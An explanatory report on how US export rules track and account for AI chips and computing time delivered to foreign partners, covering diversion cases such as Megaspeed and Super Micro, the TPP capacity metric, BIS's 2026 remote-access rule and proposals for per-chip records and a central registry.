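# Tracking and accounting for AI compute delivered to foreign partners

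## What partners receive and how it can be diverted

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Engineers also call them accelerators or GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use). Data centers often hold thousands of these chips in racks, and the companies that run the data centers either use the chips for their own work or rent out the capacity.

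American firms design the most advanced AI chips, and the United States restricts who may have them. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send the most capable ones to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has mostly refused to grant these licenses. Foreign partners are governments and companies in countries that the United States is willing to supply. They receive chips or computing time under conditions that govern where the chips stay and who uses them. Accounting for compute means keeping records so that someone can later check whether those conditions were met.

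### Three forms of delivery

A partner can receive compute in three forms, which differ in who legally owns the chips (title), who physically controls them (possession) and who can run work on them (use).

| Form of delivery | Title | Possession | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the partner owns and holds | Partner | Partner, or a data center where it rents space | Partner and any customers it takes on |
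| Chips a supplier's company operates on the partner's soil | Supplier's company | Supplier's company, under the partner country's laws | Customers of that company, the partner among them |
| Computing time sold from the supplier's own country | Supplier's company | Supplier's company, at home | Partner, for the time it buys |

When a partner buys chips outright, several firms may have owned them first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some from resellers who bought from a distributor. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, but violations are harder to prove because US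 officials can rarely see a foreign company's books without help from its government.

When Microsoft or Google equips its own data center in Malaysia, the chips leave the United States but stay with the company. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The exempt companies must file reports in exchange, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

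When a supplier sells computing time from its own country, it exports no hardware. The partner runs its work over a network. According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), chips in a US data center have never left the country, so the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 does not by its terms cover compute rented there.

Real arrangements can split these rights further. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that imports AI chips, rents space in other firms' data centers. In June 2024 it pledged its computer equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to corporate records obtained for The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The owner, landlord,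 secured creditor and paying user of a single rack can therefore be four different companies.

### Moving the chip, or lending out its use

Permission to receive compute applies to a particular place, user and purpose, whether or not the license states all three. Diversion means transferring chips, or the use of them, to a place, person or purpose outside that permission. The chips may be moved, or they may stay at their documented location while someone unauthorized uses their capacity.

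In late 2025, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte Technology delivered a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a Malaysian customer as a sample unit, and the rack later turned up in a Shanghai data center. On November 30, 2026, Gigabyte confirmed the delivery after tracing the serial numbers back to the sale (*Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, The Rakyat Post, 2026). The company said it had held every permit it needed and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. It did not name the customer or say who moved the rack.

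The Shanghai startup INF Tech gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips without moving any of them. An Indonesian company operated the chips in 32 racks in Jakarta, and INF Tech rented the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal investigation, described the deal as legal. An inspector checking serial numbers in Jakarta would have found every chip in place. Foreign users can also train models on chips abroad without connecting to them over a network. The Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025).

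Whether such rentals counted as diversion is disputed. An October 2023 BIS rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies thought the rule covered buying chips but not renting time on them. In November 2026, BIS declared that the ban had always covered rented compute, a position that the National Law Review commentary treats with open sarcasm. A rental contract from 2024 may therefore count as lawful or as a violation, depending on which reading prevails.

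*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls work only if someone can detect both kinds of diversion, and that the controls provide no way to do so.

### Units of capacity and units of work

BIS measures a chip's capacity by its total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

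TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step of the matrix arithmetic inside AI models. Chip makers conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size in bits of the largest input to the multiplication. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and multiplying by bit length roughly offsets this difference.

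The formula gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits the chip's peak is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the speed halves and the bit length doubles, so the result is the same. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Recent Nvidia chips can work faster on matrices in which at least two of every four neighboring values are zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). TPP doesn't include that extra speed because it is calculated for dense matrices.

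Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips. The rack in Shanghai, at roughly 54,000 per chip, has an aggregate TPP of about 3.9 million, the same as 246 H100s. BIS's remote-access rule also uses aggregate TPP, with a threshold of 12 million.

TPP describes what a chip could do at its theoretical best. It contains no information about what anyone did with it. For that the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP is a count of work, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. (Datasheets often write the rate as FLOPS, which invites mistakes.)

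Cloud companies tend to sell accelerator-hours, each of which is one AI chip for one hour. A record has to specify whether that hour was reserved or running. Suppose a customer reserves 1,000 H100s for 30 days. That makes 720,000 reserved accelerator-hours, even if the customer never starts a job. If the chips run the whole time, the amount of work they do depends on utilization, the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves while working. An H100 at its 16-bit peak would perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At 40 percent utilization it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, and the month's total is roughly 10²⁴. The record also needs the chip's model, since a newer chip does far more work in an hour.

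A second customer that uses 100 H100s for 300 days at the same utilization does the same total work as the first, with a tenth of the capacity. Estimating how large a training run a customer could have completed requires the total work, while estimating what it could do next month, or how fast, requires the capacity. Chips still in their crates have done no work, so capacity is the only figure available for them.

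### How much goes astray

On September 9, 2026, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, published a study of chip flows to China (C4ADS 2026). The study combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $1.7 million, in procurement contracts from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. It also identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and China.

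Fifty-six chips would not fill the Shanghai rack. But the contracts cover little more than six months, and the analysts counted only chips that a document named, although buyers often bundle them into large orders for other goods. C4ADS concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The evidence is also stronger in some cases than in others. One example in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), an earlier fact sheet on the same contracts, is a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two data center chips and ten gaming cards, which had not yet been awarded. The study is good evidence that the channels exist, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many chips pass through them.

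Researchers can only estimate the total amount of diverted compute, because some diversion goes undetected. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the 8-bit capacity of one H100). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on alleged diversions and the other on reporting about China's gray market. Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and much of the remainder depends on a guess that only about a quarter of diversion becomes public. Courts have not tested most of the allegations. About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving Super Micro employees charged by US prosecutors and the other involving a company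 called Megaspeed.

Epoch's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes deals like INF Tech's. It also excludes lawful sales, which have since become large, so an advanced American chip in China has not necessarily been diverted. US officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data cited in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

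### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, Megaspeed emerged in Singapore in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Speedmatrix, which pledged its equipment to Apex, is a Megaspeed subsidiary.

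The central suspicion about Megaspeed comes from a gap of about 50,000 Nvidia chips between its estimated imports and Nvidia's count of equipment at its sites. Bloomberg calculated from customs data that the company had imported about 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The gap needs an explanation, but it does not show that any of the chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

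US investigators had begun earlier, according to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments dated November 16, 2026 and summarized in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials made an on-site check, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against the company.

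On November 23, 2026, Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other firms, including Apex and Speedmatrix, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a license to ship them US-controlled technology, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of refusal. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the filing cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. This is an official judgment about risk, not a finding that Megaspeed diverted anything. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba has denied ever diverting restricted chips.

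Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send advanced US chips out of Malaysia, and the country's trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Customs officers were still checking whether any of the chips had left. The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents tie the Shanghai rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, but the evidence is incomplete because Gigabyte's customer is unnamed.

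Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems under an agreement to supply computing power to Apex (HeadTopics, *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*, a copy of the Reuters report). Reuters found no names of end users in the records, no indication of whether Chinese firms had logged in remotely, and no evidence of hardware reaching China. Because computing power can be rented remotely, locating all 136,000 chips in Malaysia and Indonesia would not show who had been using them.

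### Item tracking and usage accounting

Item tracking records the serial number, location and holder of each chip or server. Each handover adds an entry, starting before the chip is first switched on. Gigabyte did this after the fact when it matched the Shanghai rack to a Malaysian sale. Avellar and Grunewald describe a planned version, in which a data center submits an inventory with serial numbers and an inspector checks a random sample of it against the racks. Adding up the TPP of the listed chips gives the data center's declared capacity.

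Usage accounting records how much compute each customer used or could use over a period. It is measured in accelerator-hours, FLOP or reserved capacity, using data from meters, contracts and billing records. Avellar and Grunewald propose one form of it for export enforcement, the compute provisioning audit, in which an auditor examines how much capacity a cloud provider has made available to its customers. For the 440 systems in the Apex order, a usage account would list who had the right to run work on them, who did, and for how many hours.

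## What the rules require to be counted and reported

US export rules now require both kinds of record. Most of the duties come from one regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. It makes chip suppliers find out how much computing power foreign data centers give to companies from China and other restricted countries. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, and monthly reports on the shipments there that it exempts. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it although BIS can still amend it. The public may comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (The text has "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever a reader would expect AI, because of a presidential order.)

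### Restricted companies and covered chips

Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, controls remote access. A party needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if the party has "knowledge" that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another (reexports), and changes of user or use within a foreign country (in-country transfers). It also covers related software and technology, and servers containing the chips.

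A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The 22 embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, include China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the restriction by signing the rental contract through a subsidiary elsewhere. Apex, the Singapore unit of Alibaba that held a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment, would be restricted because of its parent.

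Chips remain controlled when they are built into a foreign product. US export rules often exempt a foreign-made item that contains only a small share of controlled American content, which is known as de minimis treatment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the exemption is unavailable here to anyone with reason to know that the item is headed for a prohibited use. The usual license exceptions are also unavailable, and BIS decides each application case by case.

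### What 12 million TPP means in hardware

BIS gave the threshold only as a number. The National Law Review commentary converted it into hardware, using the manufacturers' performance claims:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
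| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The H100 figure is 12,000,000 divided by 15,832, which comes to 757.96, rounded up. Those 758 chips would fit in 95 ordinary eight-chip servers.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but BIS never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in INF Tech's Jakarta arrangement would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, even at the B200's 36,000 TPP per chip.

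The threshold measures capacity, regardless of how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for a full year stays below it, although at 40 percent utilization those chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company that rents 758 H100s for one day is above it, despite doing less than a three-hundredth of the work. An operator can therefore apply the test using its contracts and a list of chip models, without metering anything, but it has to recalculate when it replaces hardware. Seven hundred H100s rented to Chinese customers come to about 11.1 million TPP, and replacing them with 700 B200s raises the total to 25.2 million.

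Lawyers describe the total in slightly different ways. WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests adding all restricted customers together. A summary in the National Law Review (2026) refers to access provided to "a company". The difference matters for a data center where ten Chinese startups rent 80 H100s each, because they have 12.7 million TPP together but only about 1.3 million each. A cautious operator would record both figures. If its customers share chips, it also needs a way to divide each chip's capacity among them.

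Section 744.24 counts capacity at one data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for sites to be counted together. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese customer in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million, which puts the operator over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

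### Indirect access and later changes of use

The rule covers data center access provided "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS reads "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight, it includes access by an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or supplies the company with models. If a Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s and builds a model for a firm in Beijing, only Singaporean staff will appear in the operator's login records, so the operator has to ask what the capacity is for.

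The duty also continues after delivery. If a data center starts providing access above the threshold after its chips are installed, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs its own license. WilmerHale points out that the obligation falls on whoever holds the chips or is responsible for them, including an operator that had no part in importing them. American operators are not exempt. Microsoft would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in its Malaysian data center to a Chinese company, although the same chips could have entered Malaysia without one.

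Suppliers that ship chips without a license must give the recipient a notice. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must state that providing restricted companies with compute above the threshold will require a license, and that the party using or transferring the chips for that purpose must obtain it. The notice creates a useful record, because an operator that received one will find it difficult to claim later that it didn't know the rule.

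### What a supplier is presumed to know

A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which under the export regulations includes awareness that such use is highly probable. A supplier might otherwise try to stay ignorant by asking nothing, so a note to section 744.24 sets out what information BIS expects suppliers to collect.

The supplier must obtain enough information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries. This is broader than the license test, which depends on where the headquarters is located. According to the National Law Review commentary, BIS wanted to keep companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. An operator would therefore need to record a Chinese investor's indirect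 stake in a Singaporean customer, even though the stake alone does not mean the customer is headquartered in China.

If a data center operator refuses or is unable to answer, that is a red flag and creates a presumption that the supplier has knowledge. For example, if a data center in Japan orders servers but will not disclose who its largest tenant is, the server maker must resolve that question before shipping. Otherwise, BIS can treat the server maker as though it knew the tenant was restricted.

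The presumption gives operators a commercial reason to keep good customer records, since those that cannot produce them may have trouble buying chips. But the supplier relies on the operator's own checks, and the operator wants the sale to go through, so the rule exposes refusals to answer much better than it exposes false answers.

Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions that operators now face, including who ultimately benefits from the computing, whether an intermediary is working for a restricted company, and whether a use that was acceptable at installation has since changed. A customer file completed only at signing would go out of date on all of these questions.

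### The recommender exception and the 90-day window

Section 744.24 requires no license if a restricted company uses the compute only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks, filters or suggests products or content, as online shops and social media feeds do. The exception does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and the supplier must file information about the arrangement with BIS.

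This is the only part of the new control that depends on what the chips compute, which TPP does not measure. The condition is also strict because the definition says "exclusively", so a retailer that ran a chatbot on the same rented chips overnight would lose the exception. An operator relying on the exception needs some evidence of the workload beyond the customer's word.

Data centers that were already serving restricted companies before the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Under the rule, an operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". The provision applies to operators providing a "significant" volume of compute. BIS did not define "significant" in this provision, but A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both think it probably meant the 12 million threshold. An operator with old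 Chinese contracts therefore has to count its capacity now. WilmerHale adds that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift, so it is somewhat unclear what exactly a license would authorize.

### The older 50 percent test

Section 744.24 exists alongside an older control, section 744.23(a)(3), the 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" with restricted headquarters. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS wrote that it considers a rental to be "for an entity" if the restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center. Primary means "greater than 50 percent of total compute", according to the text quoted by Holland & Knight.

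The older test depends on a customer's share of the data center, while section 744.24 depends on an absolute amount. The two can give opposite results, as these three invented data centers show:

| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP rented | Over 50 percent? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
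| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |

An operator therefore needs to know the data center's total capacity as well as the capacity each restricted company can use. Small data centers have the most reason to watch the older test. They could also cross the threshold without signing a new contract, if an unrestricted customer left and the operator retired the chips that customer had used.

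BIS claims that the older control always covered such rentals, and has told companies that violated it to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". To decide whether to report itself, a company would need to work out who used its chips as far back as 2023, from records it may have had no reason to keep.

### Compute rented inside the United States

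None of this applies to a partner or a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips were never exported. The rule also covers in-country transfers, but the National Law Review commentary notes that the regulations define such a transfer as a change within a "foreign country", so a new tenant in an American data center does not count as one. The note on customer checks likewise refers to the "foreign data center".

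The result is odd if the aim is to limit how much restricted companies can compute. Section 744.24 does not require a supplier selling 10,000 H100s' worth of computing time from Virginia to count it, but does require a count from one selling 758 H100s' worth from Johor. American investigators can easily reach a data center on American soil, which is a possible defense of the difference, but easier enforcement does not show how much computing time the customer used.

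### Whether BIS may regulate remote access

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. It issued an advisory opinion to that effect in January 2009 and reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company selling computing time "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

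WilmerHale doubts that BIS can now change course without new legislation. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended that law to cloud access, which suggests that the agency thought it needed the extra authority. Congress has not enacted the bill. The firm also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, since BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

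BIS answers that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that exporters already needed a license to ship advanced chips for restricted companies, and that the rule keeps those companies from obtaining the same capacity over a network. The rule also resembles existing controls in form, since it requires a license to move hardware or change its use, not to sell computing time.

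This answer works well for new shipments. A server maker that sends racks to a data center knowing who will rent them is exporting goods, and the government only has to regulate that export. The answer works less well for an operator whose chips arrived lawfully two years ago and who signs a Chinese customer today. Nothing crosses a border and no hardware changes hands. The only new event is the service, which BIS had placed outside its rules in 2009, so the argument depends heavily on calling that service a transfer. If a court ever narrows the rule, operators' duties after delivery look more vulnerable than suppliers' duties at the point of sale.

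### Licenses and monthly reports for five countries

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is simpler because it depends on where the chips are going, not how they will be used. Even a single restricted chip can need a license. When reviewing an application, BIS considers US national security, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review summary.

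Section 743.10 sets out the monthly reports that suppliers must file on exempt shipments to American companies and their subsidiaries. Every report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export classification of the goods
- the product name and the seller's product code (SKU)
- the TPP
- the quantity
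- the date of the transaction

Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that shipped ten GB200 racks to an American company's data center in Malaysia on Monday, November 30, 2026, had to report them the next day. BIS could calculate from the reported TPP and quantity that the company had gained about 25.9 million TPP of capacity in Malaysia. Over time, it could keep a running total for each American company in each country.

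These reports record deliveries by type and quantity. They do not include serial numbers, so BIS could not use them alone to trace a rack found in Shanghai, as Gigabyte did using its sales records. They also do not show whether the recipient has installed the chips, still has them (which the proposed Chip Security Act addresses), or has rented them out. The monthly reports can therefore cover all the chips in an American company's data center in Johor without recording that Chinese customers use them. Section 744.24 covers that use and has a separate threshold and files.

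### The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia

The United Arab Emirates has much easier terms. On July 10, 2026, BIS (2026) announced that it was moving the country into a more favored group under the export regulations, citing its status as a major US defense partner. It also approved the UAE government and "certain companies" to receive advanced AI chips and servers there without a license. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The announcement does not attach a count of chips or hours to the approval.

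Other buyers in the UAE still need a license. Holland & Knight describe an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, so a transaction with even one outside party requires a license. A&O Shearman add that BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of approval. Suppliers therefore need to record the identity of every party first, since approval depends on who the parties are and not on the size of the order.

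A preapproved data center operator still needs a license to serve some customers. Section 744.24 applies to data centers in any foreign country, and its text makes no exception for the UAE. A preapproved operator in Abu Dhabi would need a license to give a Chinese company the use of 758 H100s, even if the operator had received every chip without one.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare the two figures. If a data center declared thousands of imported chips but drew little electricity, the chips might not have been installed, or they might no longer be there. Power use cannot identify the customer, however, because chips draw about as much power for a restricted tenant as for a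 permitted one.

Possible US penalties also give Malaysia a reason to act. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export rules.

### The withdrawn program for approved data centers

BIS once had a more direct way to get records from foreign operators. Under the Data Center Validated End User program, an operator that passed a government review could receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep an inventory log and report to BIS twice a year. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, operators also had to meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or have a credible plan to meet them, and could not have ties to military or military-intelligence users in restricted countries.

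BIS revised the program in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, then announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning that rule. The text remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, along with the data center program. The general Validated End User program survives, according to the National Law Review summary.

The company that held the chips would have provided the program's logs and updated them after delivery. The monthly reports that now cover American-owned data centers in the five countries come from suppliers, who know what they shipped but may never see the racks after delivery.

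## Recording chips from shipment to installation

Suppliers know which chips they shipped and operators know which ones they installed, but chips can spend weeks or months in transit and storage in between, sometimes because the data center isn't ready for them. The chips aren't running during that time, so there is no use to meter and they can't transmit their location. Some proposed checks estimate a chip's location from how fast it responds over a network, which works only once the chip is installed and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that such checks would miss any diversion in transit. Until installation, accounting depends on documents and on people who open boxes and check the contents against them.

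### One record for each chip

The supplier can open a record for each chip before shipping it, and every later holder can add to that record. It needs these fields:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Serial number | The manufacturer's number for the chip |
| Cryptographic identity | The public half of the key pair built into the chip, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures |
| Server and rack | The server's own serial number and, after installation, its position in the data center |
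| License | The license number, or the exemption that made one unnecessary |
| Consignee | The company authorized to receive the chip, and its ultimate parent |
| Current holder | The company that physically has the chip now |
| Place | The address and the room |
| Status | In transit, stored, installed, failed, returned, lost or destroyed |
| Date of each change | The date, with the document that supports the change |

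Each holder should add new entries below the old ones instead of overwriting them, because an investigator who finds a chip in the wrong country needs the whole list of past holders.

The record has two identifiers, a serial number and a cryptographic key, because each has a weakness. Anyone can read a serial number from a label, but labels can be forged or moved. The key is much harder to fake, but the chip can only use it when it has power. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and confirming them by attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with its key. An inspector can check only the serial number of a chip in a crate, unless they unpack the server and switch it on.

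Warehouse staff usually see a crate or a server, not the chips inside, so the record needs to include the server builder's list of the chips in each server. Without that list, nobody could trace a loose chip found in Shanghai to the server it came from.

### The route of one consignment

Suppose a server builder sells 100 servers, each with eight chips, to a customer in Malaysia through a distributor and a reseller. The sale should leave a trail like this, based mostly on the documents that Avellar and Grunewald would have an auditor trace:

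| Step | Document | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The chip designer sells 800 chips to the server builder | Purchase order and commercial invoice | Who bought them, and how many |
| The builder assembles the servers | Assembly list | Which chips are in which server |
| The builder exports the servers to the distributor | License or exemption papers, end-use statement, export filing | That the export was authorized for this buyer and destination |
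| A carrier moves them | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | What the carrier accepted and where it delivered |
| The distributor sells to the reseller, and the reseller to the customer | Purchase orders, invoices, transfer forms | Who owns the servers now |
| A warehouse stores them | Receiving report and inventory log | That 100 servers arrived |
| The data center installs them | Intake record and rack map | Where each server stands |

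The export filing is the US government's main document. A US exporter submits the shipment's details electronically before the goods leave and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see these filings. Later sales between foreign companies may produce only private papers, which US officials can rarely see.

The paper trail tends to break after the distributor. There are only a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through all its paperwork isn't feasible, and would trace a random sample instead. Because papers can be forged, they expect document checks alone to work only against people of low or moderate sophistication.

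A case US prosecutors brought in March 2026 illustrates how tracking can fail at the warehouse. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three men linked to the server builder Super Micro. According to CFO Dive, the indictment describes servers shipped from the United States to the company's facilities in Taiwan, then to a buyer in Southeast Asia. The buyer allegedly had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The case involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers from 2024 and 2025.

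Prosecutors allege that the defendants then placed thousands of non-working replica servers in the warehouse where the buyer was supposed to store its purchases (Fortune, 2026). The replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial number stickers. They were meant to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, and some were allegedly prepared for a Commerce Department check in December 2025, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, inspectors could have matched every label to the shipping list even with no real servers in the building. Switching on a few of the machines would have exposed the scheme.

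### Who is liable after resale

A US seller's liability depends on "knowledge", so the seller must ask about red flags, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business or a configuration that wouldn't suit the declared site. It also can't tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

In the Malaysian example, if the reseller sent the servers to China, it would be liable, but a distributor that had made its checks and found nothing suspicious would not. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company on its own authority. A criminal case is harder because the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and then get the defendant into a US court, often by extradition.

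This limits what checking the paperwork can achieve. Avellar and Grunewald think its most practical purpose is to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. Contracts could reach further down the chain. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested requiring sellers of large volumes to make their customers agree to obtain any necessary license before reselling. A customer who broke that agreement would answer to the seller as well as to BIS.

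### A central registry

A registry would put every holder's records in one place, so an investigator would not have to visit the holders one at a time. CNAS proposed one in 2023 because BIS had "no reliable way of knowing where chips are supposed to be located". Owners would report to BIS whenever they resold, lost or destroyed a chip, and BIS would use the list to choose chips for inspection. CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million. A full program, with staff around the world and capacity for 30,000 inspections a year, would cost about $11 million a year, or roughly 5 percent of BIS's 2023 budget.

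Three years later the registry is still a proposal. BIS has license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these show what has been shipped in total rather than what a site holds today. The general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs, and BIS has withdrawn the data center program that did.

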